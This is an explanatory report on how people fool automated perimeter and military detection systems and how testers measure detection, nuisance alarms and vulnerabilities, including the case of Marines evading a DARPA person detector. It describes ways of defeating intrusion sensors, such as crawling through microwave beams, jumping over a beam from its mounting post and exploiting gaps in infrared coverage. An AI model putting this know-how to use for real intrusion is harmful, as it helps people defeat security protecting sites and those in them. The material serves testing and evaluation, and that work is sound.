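# How people fool automated military and security systems, and how such systems are tested against deception

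## What an automated defence system does and how people deceive it

An automated defence system uses sensors to determine, without human help, whether a person, a weapon or a target is present. Some systems then alert a human guard, while others act on their own, for instance by keeping a gate shut or firing. Examples include motion sensors along a prison fence, body scanners at an airport, cameras that detect people at the edge of a military base, and weapons that select a target from its image or radar echo. Each contains a detector, the part that turns sensor readings into "target" or "no target". The detector may be a simple threshold or a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of written rules.

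People have repeatedly slipped past automated defence systems, or made them react to threats that weren't there, by means as simple as an odd way of moving, a cardboard box or a wooden dummy. It is easier to see why these work after looking at how a system operates when nobody is trying to fool it.

### From the sensor to the response

A man climbs the outer fence of a nuclear power plant at night and starts across the bare strip of ground before the inner fence. His body disturbs a microwave beam that runs along the strip. The detector compares the disturbance with a preset limit and raises an alarm because the limit has been exceeded. The alarm travels by cable to a control room, where a picture of the spot appears on a screen. An officer looks at the picture, concludes that the shape is a man and not a deer, and sends guards.

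Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The man may pass under the beam through a ditch, or disturb it by less than the limit. A power cut can stop the whole chain, and many systems cannot restart afterwards without human help, according to the *Perimeter Security Sensor Technologies Handbook* (1998), a guide for the US military, police and prisons. A camera that has to turn towards the alarm may get there after the man has left, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in its 2021 handbook on protecting nuclear sites. The officer may ignore the alarm because the wind has already set off forty others that night.

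Sandia National Laboratories is a US government research centre that tests security equipment for nuclear sites. Its *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021) treats the probability of detection as the product of three probabilities: that the sensor reacts, that the alarm arrives, and that someone correctly judges its cause. If each is 90%, the probability of detection is only about 73%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also states in its 2017 report on intrusion detection that "detection without assessment is not considered detection."

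An officer can also judge the cause at different levels of detail. The IAEA suggests a picture resolution of 25 pixels per metre for noticing that something is there, about 125 for telling a person from an animal or blowing debris, and about 250 for recognising an individual. Where the system acts by itself, no officer judges the cause, so a mistake by the detector directly affects the response.

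### How the main sensors work

Engineers divide sensors into passive ones, which only receive energy, and active ones, which also send it out (Bishop, 2008, *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors*). An intruder has to hide his heat and footsteps from a passive sensor, and the changes he causes in the beam from an active one.

A passive infrared sensor, the kind in many household burglar alarms, detects changes in heat. Its lens divides the view into sensitive and insensitive segments, so the reading jumps as a warm body moves across them. Someone coming straight towards the sensor crosses fewer segments and produces a weaker signal, so the IAEA advises mounting it where intruders are likely to cross its view. The sensor works best when the person is much warmer or cooler than the background. Radiators, sunlit surfaces and insects on the lens can set it off, and heavy rain makes it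 unreliable.

Microwave sensors fill a space with radio energy and react when something moves in it. On a perimeter, the transmitter and receiver usually stand at opposite ends of a strip, typically no more than 120 metres apart. The receiver picks up the direct beam together with reflections from the ground and nearby objects, and a moving body changes this combined signal. The detection zone can be 4 metres wide and 3 metres high, but it narrows towards the antennas, so engineers overlap neighbouring beams to cover the ends. A second type of microwave sensor houses the transmitter and receiver in one unit and measures how a moving object shifts the frequency of the echo. It responds best to movement towards or away from it, while an infrared sensor responds best to movement across its view, which is one good reason to pair them. Radar also uses reflected radio signals, in some systems over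 kilometres, and gives the location, speed and route of the objects it detects.

Seismic sensors detect footsteps through the soil. They use a buried string of geophones, each containing a coil and a magnet. One of the two is fixed and the other vibrates when the ground shakes, which generates a current. According to the IAEA, these sensors detect a walker within a strip one to two metres wide. Frozen ground weakens the signal, wind shaking trees and fence posts adds to it, and light steps nearby are hard to tell from a heavy vehicle further off. Acoustic sensors detect sound. A typical glass-break sensor raises an alarm when the low thud of a blow comes just before the higher pitch of shattering glass, but keys dropped on a desk can also trigger it. Sonar sends pulses through water and detects the echoes from moving objects.

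Ordinary cameras need light and have a shorter range in fog, rain or snow. Near-infrared cameras have built-in lamps, which attract insects and spiders that cause false alarms. A thermal camera forms its picture from the heat radiation objects give off, so it needs no lamp and shadows don't affect it. However, it can miss a person who is about as warm as the ground behind him. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance*, a survey of the field by Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2022), estimates that a thermal camera costs at least six times as much as a colour camera.

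### Thresholds, training and distribution shift

According to the *Perimeter Security Sensor Technologies Handbook*, virtually every sensor on the market in the 1990s worked by establishing a norm and signalling when a reading strayed past a preset threshold. Microwave beams work this way, as does simple video motion detection, which compares each frame with the previous one or with a stored picture of the empty scene. Such a detector has no model of a human being and reacts to any large enough change, whatever the cause. This method is crude but useful to testers, because an engineer who knows the threshold and the physics can work out roughly what will set the detector off.

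To build a trained detector, developers collect many pictures, mark where the people are, and run a program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the marks. The finished network scores each new picture by how strongly it resembles the marked examples. It can ignore a waving branch that would trip a motion detector. But the developers never specified what the network uses to recognise a person, so no one can tell from the design which people it will miss. Testers have to find out by trying, and some researchers compute printed patterns, known as adversarial patches, that make networks fail.

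Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose the training pictures mostly show people upright in good light, but the detector is mounted over a dark field where somebody is crawling through the grass. Its training included hardly any pictures like this, so the accuracy its makers measured on pictures like the old ones no longer applies. Lohani and colleagues write that humans are still difficult to detect when they are crawling, partly hidden or in darkness, even after the large gains that neural networks brought.

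A shortage of training data makes the problem worse. In 2022 Lohani and colleagues knew of only one established dataset made specifically for intrusion detection, filmed for the UK Home Office at two fences. Its intruders walk, run, crawl and roll, some of them carrying ladders, and its distractions include bats, foxes and blowing litter. A good score on this dataset shows only that a detector works at those two places and on the behaviour the filmmakers thought to include.

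Changed conditions also make threshold detectors less reliable, as the example of the geophone in frozen soil shows. But an engineer can see the cause of that problem and turn up the sensitivity for the winter. With a trained detector, the engineer may not even be able to tell that anything has changed.

### Missed intruders against needless alarms

Lowering a sensor's alarm threshold lets it detect an intruder who crawls slowly, but also lets gusts of wind and rabbits set off false alarms. The same trade-off applies to a trained detector, because someone has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm. Lohani and colleagues report that designers of video systems tend to accept some false alarms because they regard a missed intruder as a major failure.

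*Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) reproduces a radar screen that displayed about 100 nuisance alarms, meaning alarms with a real but harmless cause, and one real intruder during a brief, light shower. The radar had detected the intruder, but no operator could realistically have picked out the right mark. Teaching notes from Sandia National Laboratories (2015) call this the "cry wolf" problem, and Aragon and colleagues even write that detection drops to zero at some critical rate of needless alarms. A more sensitive setting can therefore make the sensor more likely to detect an intruder and still lower the chance that anyone stops the intruder.

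Strictly speaking, a false alarm is one for which no outside cause can be found. Faulty electronics produce some of these alarms, but Aragon and colleagues point out that an intruder testing the sensor could produce others, so dismissing them all as faults is risky.

One remedy is to sound the alarm only when two sensors agree. This reduces nuisance alarms but may also reduce detection, since an intruder needs to evade only one of the two. Russell's plan concerns a more ambitious remedy, an algorithm that Sandia developed with a small company. It combines readings from radar, laser and thermal cameras into tracks and raises an alarm only when a track shows deliberate motion towards the site. The sensors can then run at high sensitivity while the algorithm filters out signals from rain. In nearly all the trials that Russell lists, it both improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms. After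 hearing the results in 2024, the NRC asked for a study of the algorithm's vulnerabilities. The request makes sense because the algorithm works well as long as intruders move in the way it was designed to detect, and earlier tests with walkers and runners could not show what happens when intruders try to avoid moving that way.

### Five kinds of deception

Aragon and colleagues sort the ways of defeating a sensor into bypass and spoofing. For systems that also identify targets and call out a response, five kinds are more useful:

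- Bypass is getting past a sensor by staying outside the space it covers, for example by using the sensor's own mounting post to jump over its beam, a possibility that the NRC illustrates with a photograph from a test.
- Spoofing is passing through the covered space without setting off an alarm. Crawling through a microwave beam is the standard example.
- In imitation of something harmless, the system registers the intruder and takes him for something else, as when US Marines approached a trained detector under a cardboard box.
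- A decoy is a false target meant to be detected and acted on, such as a wooden rocket launcher that draws a real missile.
- Wearing down the response means setting off the alarm again and again, with nothing there to find, until the guards stop coming.

Imitation is a form of spoofing that targets the detector's categories more than the physics of the sensor. Decoys and repeated alarms differ because they succeed when the sensor reacts exactly as designed. A defender who raises the sensitivity therefore leaves less room for spoofing but gives an opponent more ways to cause alarms.

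The NRC expects the sites it licenses to detect intruders who use stealth, deceit or force. This report covers how people physically deceive sensors, and leaves out force. Breaking into the computers behind the sensors and jamming their radio signals take different skills and are tested separately, so the report discusses them only where a case combines them with physical deception. Russell's plan at Sandia is also limited to physical attacks, because the software was still in development and not ready for a computer security analysis.

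### Why chosen failure differs from chance failure

Rain does not look for the weak spot in a sensor. An intruder may, and this changes what a test result means.

Suppose a detector catches 98 of 100 people in a trial, and the two it misses are the only two who rolled along the ground. It will miss about one in fifty future intruders if they move like the people in the trial, but it may miss nearly all of them if they hear that rolling works. The 98 per cent figure was correct for the mix of behaviour in the trial, which the opponent has since changed. In machine learning, this is called a distribution shift, and here the opponent has caused it on purpose.

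The Sandia teaching notes say that any sensor's probability of detection depends on the adversary's capabilities, among many other things. A salesman may quote a figure of 0.97, but it is useless without a description of the test. Bishop lists the conditions that affect the probability, and the intruder can choose several of them: his speed, his method of crossing and, if he is prepared to wait, the weather. He can also combine them to defeat more than one sensor. If two sensors each miss one intruder in ten by chance, and their failures are independent, together they will miss only one in a hundred. But the failures are no longer independent if the intruder picks a night and a way of moving that both sensors detect poorly. Aragon and colleagues recommend combining sensors that work on different physical principles, because this makes it harder to find conditions that defeat them all.

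Average performance is still a fair guide to how a system will do against an intruder who knows nothing about it and gets a single try, because he is not far from a random draw. Discovering weaknesses also takes effort. Testers can establish fairly easily how far a person must stay from a sensor to avoid it, whereas spoofing takes more knowledge of the device, more time and more money. The usefulness of the average therefore depends largely on what the likely opponents know, how often they can practise, and whether one who succeeds can tell the others.

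Testers search for the same weaknesses as attackers, and the search has no natural end because no number of failed attacks proves that a system has no weakness. For high-security sites, Aragon and colleagues advise setting aside about a tenth of the test budget for this work, partly to limit it. They add that a weakness found this way may be reason enough to reject a sensor that performed impressively under normal conditions.

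## Measuring detection and needless alarms

Testers first measure how a sensor performs against people who are not trying to beat it. Aragon and colleagues recommend a fixed order: crossings in ideal conditions, some of the same crossings in bad conditions, weeks of recording nuisance alarms, and finally deliberate attempts to defeat the sensor. This order saves money because a sensor that cannot detect a walker on a calm, dry day will not detect a crawler in a storm, so testing can stop early unless the sponsor wants to pay to help the manufacturer fix it.

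They also advise testers to run the equipment themselves. When one team evaluated several counter-drone systems costing about a million dollars each, it paid the manufacturers to install them and stand by while the team ran its own list of tests. The team found bugs and manufacturers' workarounds, both of which a demonstration arranged by the seller would probably have hidden.

### Walkers, crawlers and an aluminium ball

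The core of a test plan is the test matrix, a table that lists each way of crossing the detection zone and each place where someone will try it. Aragon and colleagues illustrate it with sample data for a hypothetical passive infrared sensor, mounted 2.4 metres up the wall of a large conference room. Masking tape on the floor marks out a quarter circle in front of the sensor. A small volunteer crosses this area at 0.3 metres a second, three times at each of eleven distances from the sensor. The volunteer does this both walking and crawling, starting from each side, so the matrix has four rows of 33 crossings, or 132 in all. Before each crossing, the volunteer stands still outside the zone for 30 seconds so that the sensor can settle. Adding a second speed would double the total to 264.

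In the sample data the sensor detects all 132 crossings. Like other infrared sensors, it does less well when people walk or crawl straight towards it. The manufacturer advertises a range of 9.1 metres, but on average the sensor first reacts to a large walker at 7.2 metres and to a small crawler at 4.3 metres. The distance can change sharply between neighbouring paths. On one path the small crawler gets within 2.1 metres before the alarm sounds, while on the next, ten degrees to the side, it sounds at 7 metres, probably because of gaps between the segments of the lens. Aragon and colleagues would still use this sensor, and would add others if one sensor leaves a path uncovered.

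Their outdoor example is a microwave sensor with its transmitter and receiver 116 metres apart. A small person runs, walks and crawls through the beam at points three metres apart. The runner moves at about 5 metres a second and the crawler at only 0.15, so the crawling tests take a long time. To save effort, testers can stand outside the beam and drag an aluminium ball, 30 centimetres across, through it on a rope. Aragon and colleagues report that the ball and a slow crawler give very similar results with a microwave sensor. Indoors, the crawler may lie on a mechanic's creeper, the wheeled board used to slide under cars. The creeper needs a separate check because someone rolling on it does not move his arms and legs as a crawler does.

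The matrix also has deliberate gaps. Aragon and colleagues list rolling among the intruder's possible postures but don't include it in the tests, noting that each extra way of moving adds to the cost. That is reasonable, since no team can test everything, but it means a buyer who reads "detects runners, walkers and crawlers" has no figure for someone who rolls.

Testers repeat some of the same crossings in rain, fog, dust or high wind, and compare the results with those from the same crossings in good weather. The figures for bad weather usually rest on fewer trials, because testers cannot schedule a storm and few teams could complete hundreds of crossings while one lasts.

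### How many crossings are enough

Suppose a sensor detects exactly 90% of crossings. The chance that it detects two in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that it detects n in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times. A worse sensor has an even smaller chance. Testers who want to claim "at least 90%" therefore ask for a run of successes so long that a sensor at or below 90% would manage it at most 5% of the time:

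0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

Testers need 29 crossings without a miss to show 90% detection at 95% confidence, which engineers shorten to 90/95. In the table that Aragon and colleagues use for 30 crossings, 30 detections support a rate of 90.5%, 29 support 85%, and 28 support 80%.

A team that wants to allow one miss and still claim 90% needs more crossings. It has to add the chance of exactly one miss, which can fall on any of the n crossings:

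0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This first holds at 46 crossings, where the left side is 0.048. Allowing two misses takes 61.

The 95% means that a sensor that falls short would pass a single attempt at the test at most 5% of the time, not that a sensor that passes has a 95% chance of being good. A sensor that detects exactly 90% of crossings has about a 4% chance of detecting 30 in a row, so a manufacturer who repeats the test without disclosing it will pass after 24 attempts on average. Buyers should ask how many times the manufacturer ran the test. Even a decent sensor that detects 95% of crossings will detect 30 in a row only about a fifth of the time, so a failed test may just mean that the team needs more data.

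The same formula gives the detection rate that a clean run of any length supports:

| Crossings, all detected | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

These calculations assume that every crossing has the same chance of detection and that the result of one does not affect the next. The infrared example fits this only loosely, because its 33 walks from one side were three tries at each of eleven distances. Treated as 33 identical trials, they support a detection rate of 91%. For an intruder who always crosses at 4.5 metres, the direct evidence is three detections in three tries, which supports a rate of only 37% according to the table. The microwave matrix has only one try for each way of moving at each point.

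Physics partly makes up for this, since a microwave beam usually changes gradually along its length. A detection at 30 metres is therefore some evidence about 33 metres. Relying heavily on such evidence is risky, though, because ten degrees made a difference of almost five metres for the small crawler in the infrared example.

People and equipment vary too. Aragon and colleagues prefer to use the same two volunteers for all the crossings, because this makes the effects of other variables easier to see, and their infrared example uses only one sensor unit. Thirty crossings by one person in front of one unit are good evidence about that person and unit, but weaker evidence about others. The volunteer's build also matters. The "small" category stands for someone who weighs about 45 kilograms, but the small volunteer in the example weighs 68. Aragon and colleagues therefore ask testers to record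 actual heights and weights.

An opponent who chooses his distance and posture, and repeats whatever worked, breaks both assumptions. Aragon and colleagues partly address this by asking for 30 walks, 30 slow walks and 30 crawls, with a separate result for each type of movement, so that easy detections of walkers don't obscure missed crawlers. But even a large sample can't show how well the system detects a way of moving that nobody tried.

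### Counting nuisance alarms

Aragon and colleagues call the rates of nuisance and false alarms the most overlooked measures of a sensor. They describe buyers who admire a screen that draws coloured boxes around intruders, install the product, and are then overwhelmed by alarms. Sellers readily demonstrate detection but are less willing to discuss nuisance and false alarms. Aragon and colleagues suggest that buyers at least try the sensor at their own site, or a similar one, for 10 to 30 days before paying for it.

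In a full evaluation, testers look for the least sensitive setting at which the sensor still detects everything it must. They note the settings and keep them fixed while they record alarms. Otherwise, a sensor could detect well at one setting and produce few needless alarms at another, but never do both at the same setting. The test crossings take a few days, but recording alarms can take months. A video recorder keeps the five seconds before and after each alarm, and someone watches the clip to find the cause.

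In the microwave example, 30 days of recording produced 48 nuisance alarms and four false alarms. Snow caused 38 of the nuisance alarms, coyotes six and a badger two. The wind caused another by knocking an orange cone into the beam. The average was 1.6 nuisance alarms a day, above the example's limit of one a day. Without the snow, the average was 0.3, so Aragon and colleagues consider the sensor suitable for a site where it never snows. The manufacturer suggested a water-repellent coating to stop snow from building up on the housing.

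The sensor would have passed if the snowstorm had come a month later, and its buyers would have discovered the problem in their first winter. The daily average also does not show that most of the alarms came during that one storm.

Longer trials reduce this element of luck. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises British government and infrastructure sites. Its *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes* describes the NPSA's own trials, which last 250 to 254 days for most types of sensor. The trials use staged attacks to measure the detection rate, and separately measure what the NPSA calls the false alarm rate. A sensor that passes gets one of three classes based on how capable an attacker it can resist, which is more useful to a buyer than a single percentage. However, the classes are open only to government and infrastructure sites, and in December 2023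 four of the five product categories were closed to new submissions.

Even a sensor that meets its limit can produce a great many alarms. Aragon and colleagues give a typical ceiling for outdoor sensors of three nuisance alarms a day each, averaged over 30 days. Take a site with 40 such sensors, all exactly at the ceiling:

40 sensors × 3 alarms × 365 days = 43,800 nuisance alarms a year

That is 120 nuisance alarms a day, or one every twelve minutes. If one person a year tries to get in, and the sensors are certain to detect him, only one alarm in 43,801 is real. This proportion would hardly change if the sensors detected only 90% of intruders, because nearly all the alarms would still be nuisance alarms. False alarms at the typical limit of one a day for each outdoor sensor would add another 14,600 a year.

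Better sensors cause far fewer nuisance alarms, but most alarms would still not be real. At the snow-free rate in the microwave example, ten nuisance alarms in 30 days, the same site would get about 4,900 a year. Indoor sensors have a much stricter limit of three nuisance alarms in 100 days, at which forty sensors would produce 438 a year. Buyers therefore need to multiply the limit for each sensor by the number of sensors before they sign a contract. The guards who answer these alarms also need to be tested separately.

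### The British test for video analytics

Video analytics software analyses camera footage and raises an alarm when it recognises an event. Testers can replay the same recording to every product, which they cannot do with a microwave beam. The British government launched a shared library of footage for this purpose, called i-LIDS, in 2006. Its user guide, the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), covers several tasks, including the detection of abandoned bags and parked vehicles. The task closest to perimeter security is the sterile zone, a strip between two security fences where nobody should be. Its footage is the intrusion dataset introduced in the previous section.

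The Home Office divided the footage for each task into three equivalent sets. Manufacturers could obtain one for training their software and one for checking it. The government kept the third private and used it to judge submitted products, so manufacturers could not tune their software to the exact scenes in the final test. They could still tune it to the camera positions, and the rules asked for a channel optimised for each view.

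A product had ten seconds from the start of an intrusion to raise an alarm. The testers ignored repeated alarms within that time and counted any later alarm as false. This limit is lenient for runners, since someone moving at 5 metres a second covers 50 metres in ten seconds and may be over the fence by then. It is strict for crawlers, who advance only a metre and a half in that time at 0.15 metres a second. Software that detected a crawler after twelve seconds would still be useful to a guard, but the testers would count one missed intrusion and one false alarm. Lohani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the evaluation method had several drawbacks and that few researchers had adopted it.

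The score combines two numbers. Recall, r, is the share of real intrusions that raised an alarm, and precision, p, is the share of alarms that had a real intrusion behind them. The Home Office counted all other alarms as false, whether a fox or a software fault had caused them. The formula is a weighted average of a kind that punishes a low value in either number:

F1 = (α + 1)rp / (r + αp)

The weight α, which the guide calls the recall bias, sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The guide's own example is a product for detecting parked vehicles, with a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.80 and an α of 0.55:

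F1 = (1.55 × 0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 + 0.55 × 0.80) = 0.496 / 0.84 ≈ 0.59

When α is below 1, precision counts for more than recall. For the sterile zone, the Home Office set α at 0.65 if a guard has to respond to the alarm at once, and at 75 if the alarm only starts a recording for later viewing. The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two products. In a hypothetical example, product A has a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.80, while product B has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40. For live alerts, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.50, even though A misses most of the intruders. For recordings, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.79.

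Favouring precision is defensible, given what needless alarms do to a control room, but it has odd consequences. Manufacturers needed a score of at least 0.7 on the public test footage to enter the government's trial. For live alerts in the sterile zone, a product that never raised a false alarm could reach that score while missing more than half of the intrusions. The scores needed to pass the trial itself were considerably higher, but the Home Office kept them secret. It is therefore worth asking for the recall and precision behind any F1 score.

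Precision is also far higher on test footage than it will be at a real fence, because actors stage intrusions much more often than real ones happen. A product that catches 90 of 100 acted intrusions in 24 hours of footage and raises ten false alarms has a precision of 0.90. At a site with the same ten false alarms a day but one intrusion a year, only about one alarm in 4,000 will be real, even though the software is no worse and its recall may be the same. False alarms per day would be a much better figure to carry over from the test to the site.

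Appendix I of the guide lists how the actors moved through the sterile zone. They walked, ran, crawled, rolled, crept, dragged their bodies along the ground, and walked and ran in a crouch. They came alone or in pairs, and approached the fence head-on or diagonally. The list covers a wider range than the Sandia microwave matrix and includes rolling, which Aragon and colleagues left out. But the manufacturers also had the list, along with films of every item on it. It does not include disguises or hiding behind an object, so a high score does not show whether a system would detect an intruder who used either.

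The government stopped distributing the library's footage after 30 November 2014, according to its web page *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, although the testing company BRE continued to evaluate products commercially. A later notice, BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, reports that the programme has shut down and that the NPSA would consult on a replacement until April 2025.

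The closest thing to a successor to i-LIDS is an international standard for testing and grading video analytics, published in February 2026 by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical equipment. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) keeps much of the i-LIDS design, including sterile zones and separate footage for training, testing and evaluation. It also grades the difficulty of the test, for example by how much of the target is hidden, how extreme the weather is, and whether vibration shakes the camera. A European edition followed, and EVS's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) has been valid in Estonia since April. Grading difficulty should make it harder to sell a product on its performance in good weather. But the grades still mostly describe the scene, and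 a grade for heavy rain is little help in predicting how a product would perform against an intruder who has studied it.

### A failure without any deception

A trained detector can do badly in a new setting even when nobody is trying to fool it. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program performed well in perfect conditions, using data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*).

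Simpson said that the program was confident of being right 90% of the time but was actually right about 25% of the time, and he called it "confidently wrong". The 90% in the headline is therefore not the program's accuracy before the change, which he didn't give. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Simpson was talking about a test. He also didn't say how many pictures were used, or whether the errors were missed missiles, false alarms or both. The case is good evidence that such a collapse can happen, but not of how large it usually is.

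The gap between confidence and accuracy is a bigger problem than low accuracy alone, and Simpson thought so too. A network's confidence scores don't necessarily match how often its answers are right. Testers can check this by collecting all the answers with a confidence of around 90% and seeing whether about 90% of them are correct. But if they use only pictures from the old sensor, they learn little about how well the scores match accuracy on the new one. An operator who trusts only high-confidence answers isn't protected, because wrong answers can have high confidence too.

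Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted in Defense One, calls this kind of program brittle because it learned from too many pictures of one type and too few from other angles, distances or conditions. This is the distribution shift described in the previous section. Testers can address it by including the viewing angle, the type of sensor and the number of targets as rows in the test matrix, just as they include walking and crawling for a fence sensor. It also helps to change them one at a time. All three changed together in Simpson's example, so his account doesn't show which one caused the failure.

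Detection is harder to measure for weapons than for fences. A test team can have a volunteer crawl past a sensor 30 times, but it cannot arrange to photograph a foreign army's missile launchers from 30 different angles. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, whereas the military may have plenty of pictures of a launcher from overhead and almost none from the side. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. These may well improve training, but if the test pictures come from the same generator, a good result may show only that the program recognises that generator's synthetic missiles.

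## Letting people try to get past: the Marines and the DARPA sensor

In the tests described so far, people moved in ways planned in advance. In a vulnerability test, the testers look for any way past the sensor that an intruder might find. The best-known public example is a game in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot without triggering its person detector. All eight succeeded, two of them under a cardboard box. The game illustrates well what such a test can reveal, but it is poorly documented and the press got some of it wrong.

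### How testers look for weaknesses

Aragon and colleagues assume that every sensor has weaknesses. They tell testers to look for them in the sensor's physics and signal processing, its installation, the site conditions and the procedures of the people who use it. A microwave sensor in good working order can still miss intruders because someone mounted it over a ditch, or because the guards switch it off whenever the gardeners come.

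Earlier tests often show where to start. In the infrared example, the small crawler got much closer to the sensor along one path than along the next, so a tester looking for weaknesses would start with that path.

Testers can also use physics to identify the hardest case. For cheap security radars developed from the car industry's work on avoiding collisions, Aragon and colleagues suggest that the worst case is a person crawling slowly across the far end of the strip, typically 100 metres away. If the radar's view is wide enough for it to stand in the middle of the strip, the far end is only 50 metres away, and the test becomes easier.

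A vulnerability test usually has no pass mark, unlike an ordinary detection test, which might require 30 detections in 30 crossings. This is because buyers expect a sensor to have no serious weaknesses but rarely make this a written requirement. When testers find a weakness, the sponsor has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. That decision is easier early in a project, while designers can still change the system.

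Trials like these can prove that a detector has a weakness but not that it has none, which is the reason for the cap of about a tenth of the test budget. As a rough illustration, suppose that one idea in twenty would beat a certain detector and that testers pick their ideas at random. The chance that eight ideas all fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The team would need 14 ideas for a better than even chance of finding a weakness, and 45 for a 90% chance. Skilled testers do better than random guessing, but a patient opponent may have time to try far more than 45 ideas.

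Agencies often classify serious weaknesses to keep them from adversaries, and Aragon and colleagues leave the details of their search methods out of the manual for similar reasons. Published failures therefore probably come more from prototypes and old equipment than from systems in use, and a buyer who finds none for a product has learned very little about it.

### Scripted tests and free play

A scripted test follows a matrix of crossings like those in the previous section. In a free-play test, a red team (people permitted to play the adversary) chooses its own tactics.

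Scripted tests produce a detection rate for a stated way of moving. Another team can repeat them on a rival product, or on the same product after a software update, and compare the results. But scripted tests can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to put in the matrix. Free play can, because the red team has every reason to try things that would look silly in a test plan. The red team's success rate is much less informative, though, because it depends on what the team knows and how inventive it is. If five attempts out of ten succeed, the next team may manage none or all ten. This also makes it hard to compare products that faced different red teams.

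Testers can get the benefits of both methods by starting with free play. When the red team gets past the sensor, the testers add the red team's trick to the matrix and repeat it. If the sensor misses all 29 crossings in which the trick is used, they can say with 95% confidence that it detects the trick less than 10% of the time. This is the same calculation used for the 90/95 requirement, with misses in place of detections.

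Free play is especially useful with trained detectors. Their design doesn't show which people they will miss, so the red team's best guide is a record of the training data. If everyone in the training pictures walks upright, then crawling, rolling or carrying something large is worth trying. Even with that record, testers are unlikely to think of everything that Marines would try if left to improvise.

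The organisers have to decide how much the red team may know about the sensor, how many attempts it gets and whether it can see when the sensor reacts. A team that sees every alarm can drop the tactics that fail and refine those that nearly work. An army that has captured one of the sensors can do the same, but burglars rarely can. A report on a free-play test should state these conditions so that readers can tell what kind of opponent the result applies to.

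### Six days of walking and one day of play

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. One of its programmes, Squad X Core Technologies, was meant to give soldiers on foot the kind of information aircraft and vehicle crews already had. DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015) lists nine organisations with initial contracts and four areas of research. One area included detecting threats automatically at the pace of a squad.

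Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story of the game in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). His source is Phil Root, an Army lieutenant colonel who managed the programme. The fullest press account is Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. In an interview for that article, Scharre said DARPA wanted to identify people in complex urban environments and sense anyone approaching the squad. Root told him that people are harder to recognise than tanks, because a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or holding a weapon.

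For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and the Marines had to approach it from a long way off. Anyone who touched it without setting off the detector would win.

The robot detected none of the eight Marines. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two approached under a cardboard box, and Root recalls that "you could hear them giggling the whole time." One Marine stripped a fir tree and walked along behind its branches. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* includes an excerpt in which Root says that this Marine's smile was about all one could see of him. The press accounts don't explain how the other three got through.

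PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* suggests that the Marines got the idea for the box from Metal Gear Solid, a video game series whose hero hides in one. This is a plausible guess. Red teams can get ideas from places where an engineer would not look.

### Why the detector missed them

Scharre's explanation is distribution shift. The training data showed people walking, and on the seventh day nobody walked in the ordinary way.

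Unfamiliarity with the Marines can't explain the detector's failure, because they had provided its training data, which included pictures of their faces, builds and uniforms. Distance can't fully explain it either. A person 300 metres away may fill only a few pixels, but the Marines came close enough to touch the robot.

The somersaulting Marines did nothing to hide their bodies, but their shape and movement differed from a walker's. A walking person is much taller than wide, with the head at the top and the legs swinging in a regular rhythm. A somersaulting person is rounder, and his head and feet keep changing places. If the training pictures showed only people walking, the network could learn to rely on the upright outline or the rhythm of the legs, because doing so would not have caused errors on those pictures.

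The box hid even the arms and legs. The detector may have been right in a narrow sense, because a picture of a closed box shows no person. A human guard would still have been suspicious, since he knows that boxes don't move by themselves, but a moving box looked nothing like the people in the detector's training pictures.

The Marine disguised as a fir tree took advantage of a trained detector's ability to ignore waving branches, which developers normally want. A simple motion detector would probably have reacted to him, to the box and to the somersaults, but also to passing dogs. Using both detectors together might therefore have exposed the Marines, but only if either one could raise the alarm on its own, and the squad would then have had to put up with many more nuisance alarms.

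A guard at a screen would not have helped if he looked only when the detector raised an alarm. The robot could have used the giggling to detect people only if it had a microphone and software that treated laughter as a sign of them.

Distribution shift fits these facts well, but the accounts include no measurements that would confirm it, such as the detector's scores during each approach. The detector may, for instance, have given the somersaulting Marines a score just below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold might then have caught them, though not the pair in the box. Press reports also disagree about who offered the explanation. PetaPixel attributes the sentence about training on walking humans to Root, whereas Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) attributes it to Scharre. If it is Scharre's, it is a writer's interpretation and not necessarily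 the engineers' diagnosis.

### What supports the story

The press reports all go back to Scharre's book, which relies on Root's memory. Root managed the programme and the story doesn't flatter it, which makes his account more credible. But he was retelling an entertaining episode some time afterwards, so details such as the 300 metres may be approximate. None of the accounts cites a test report.

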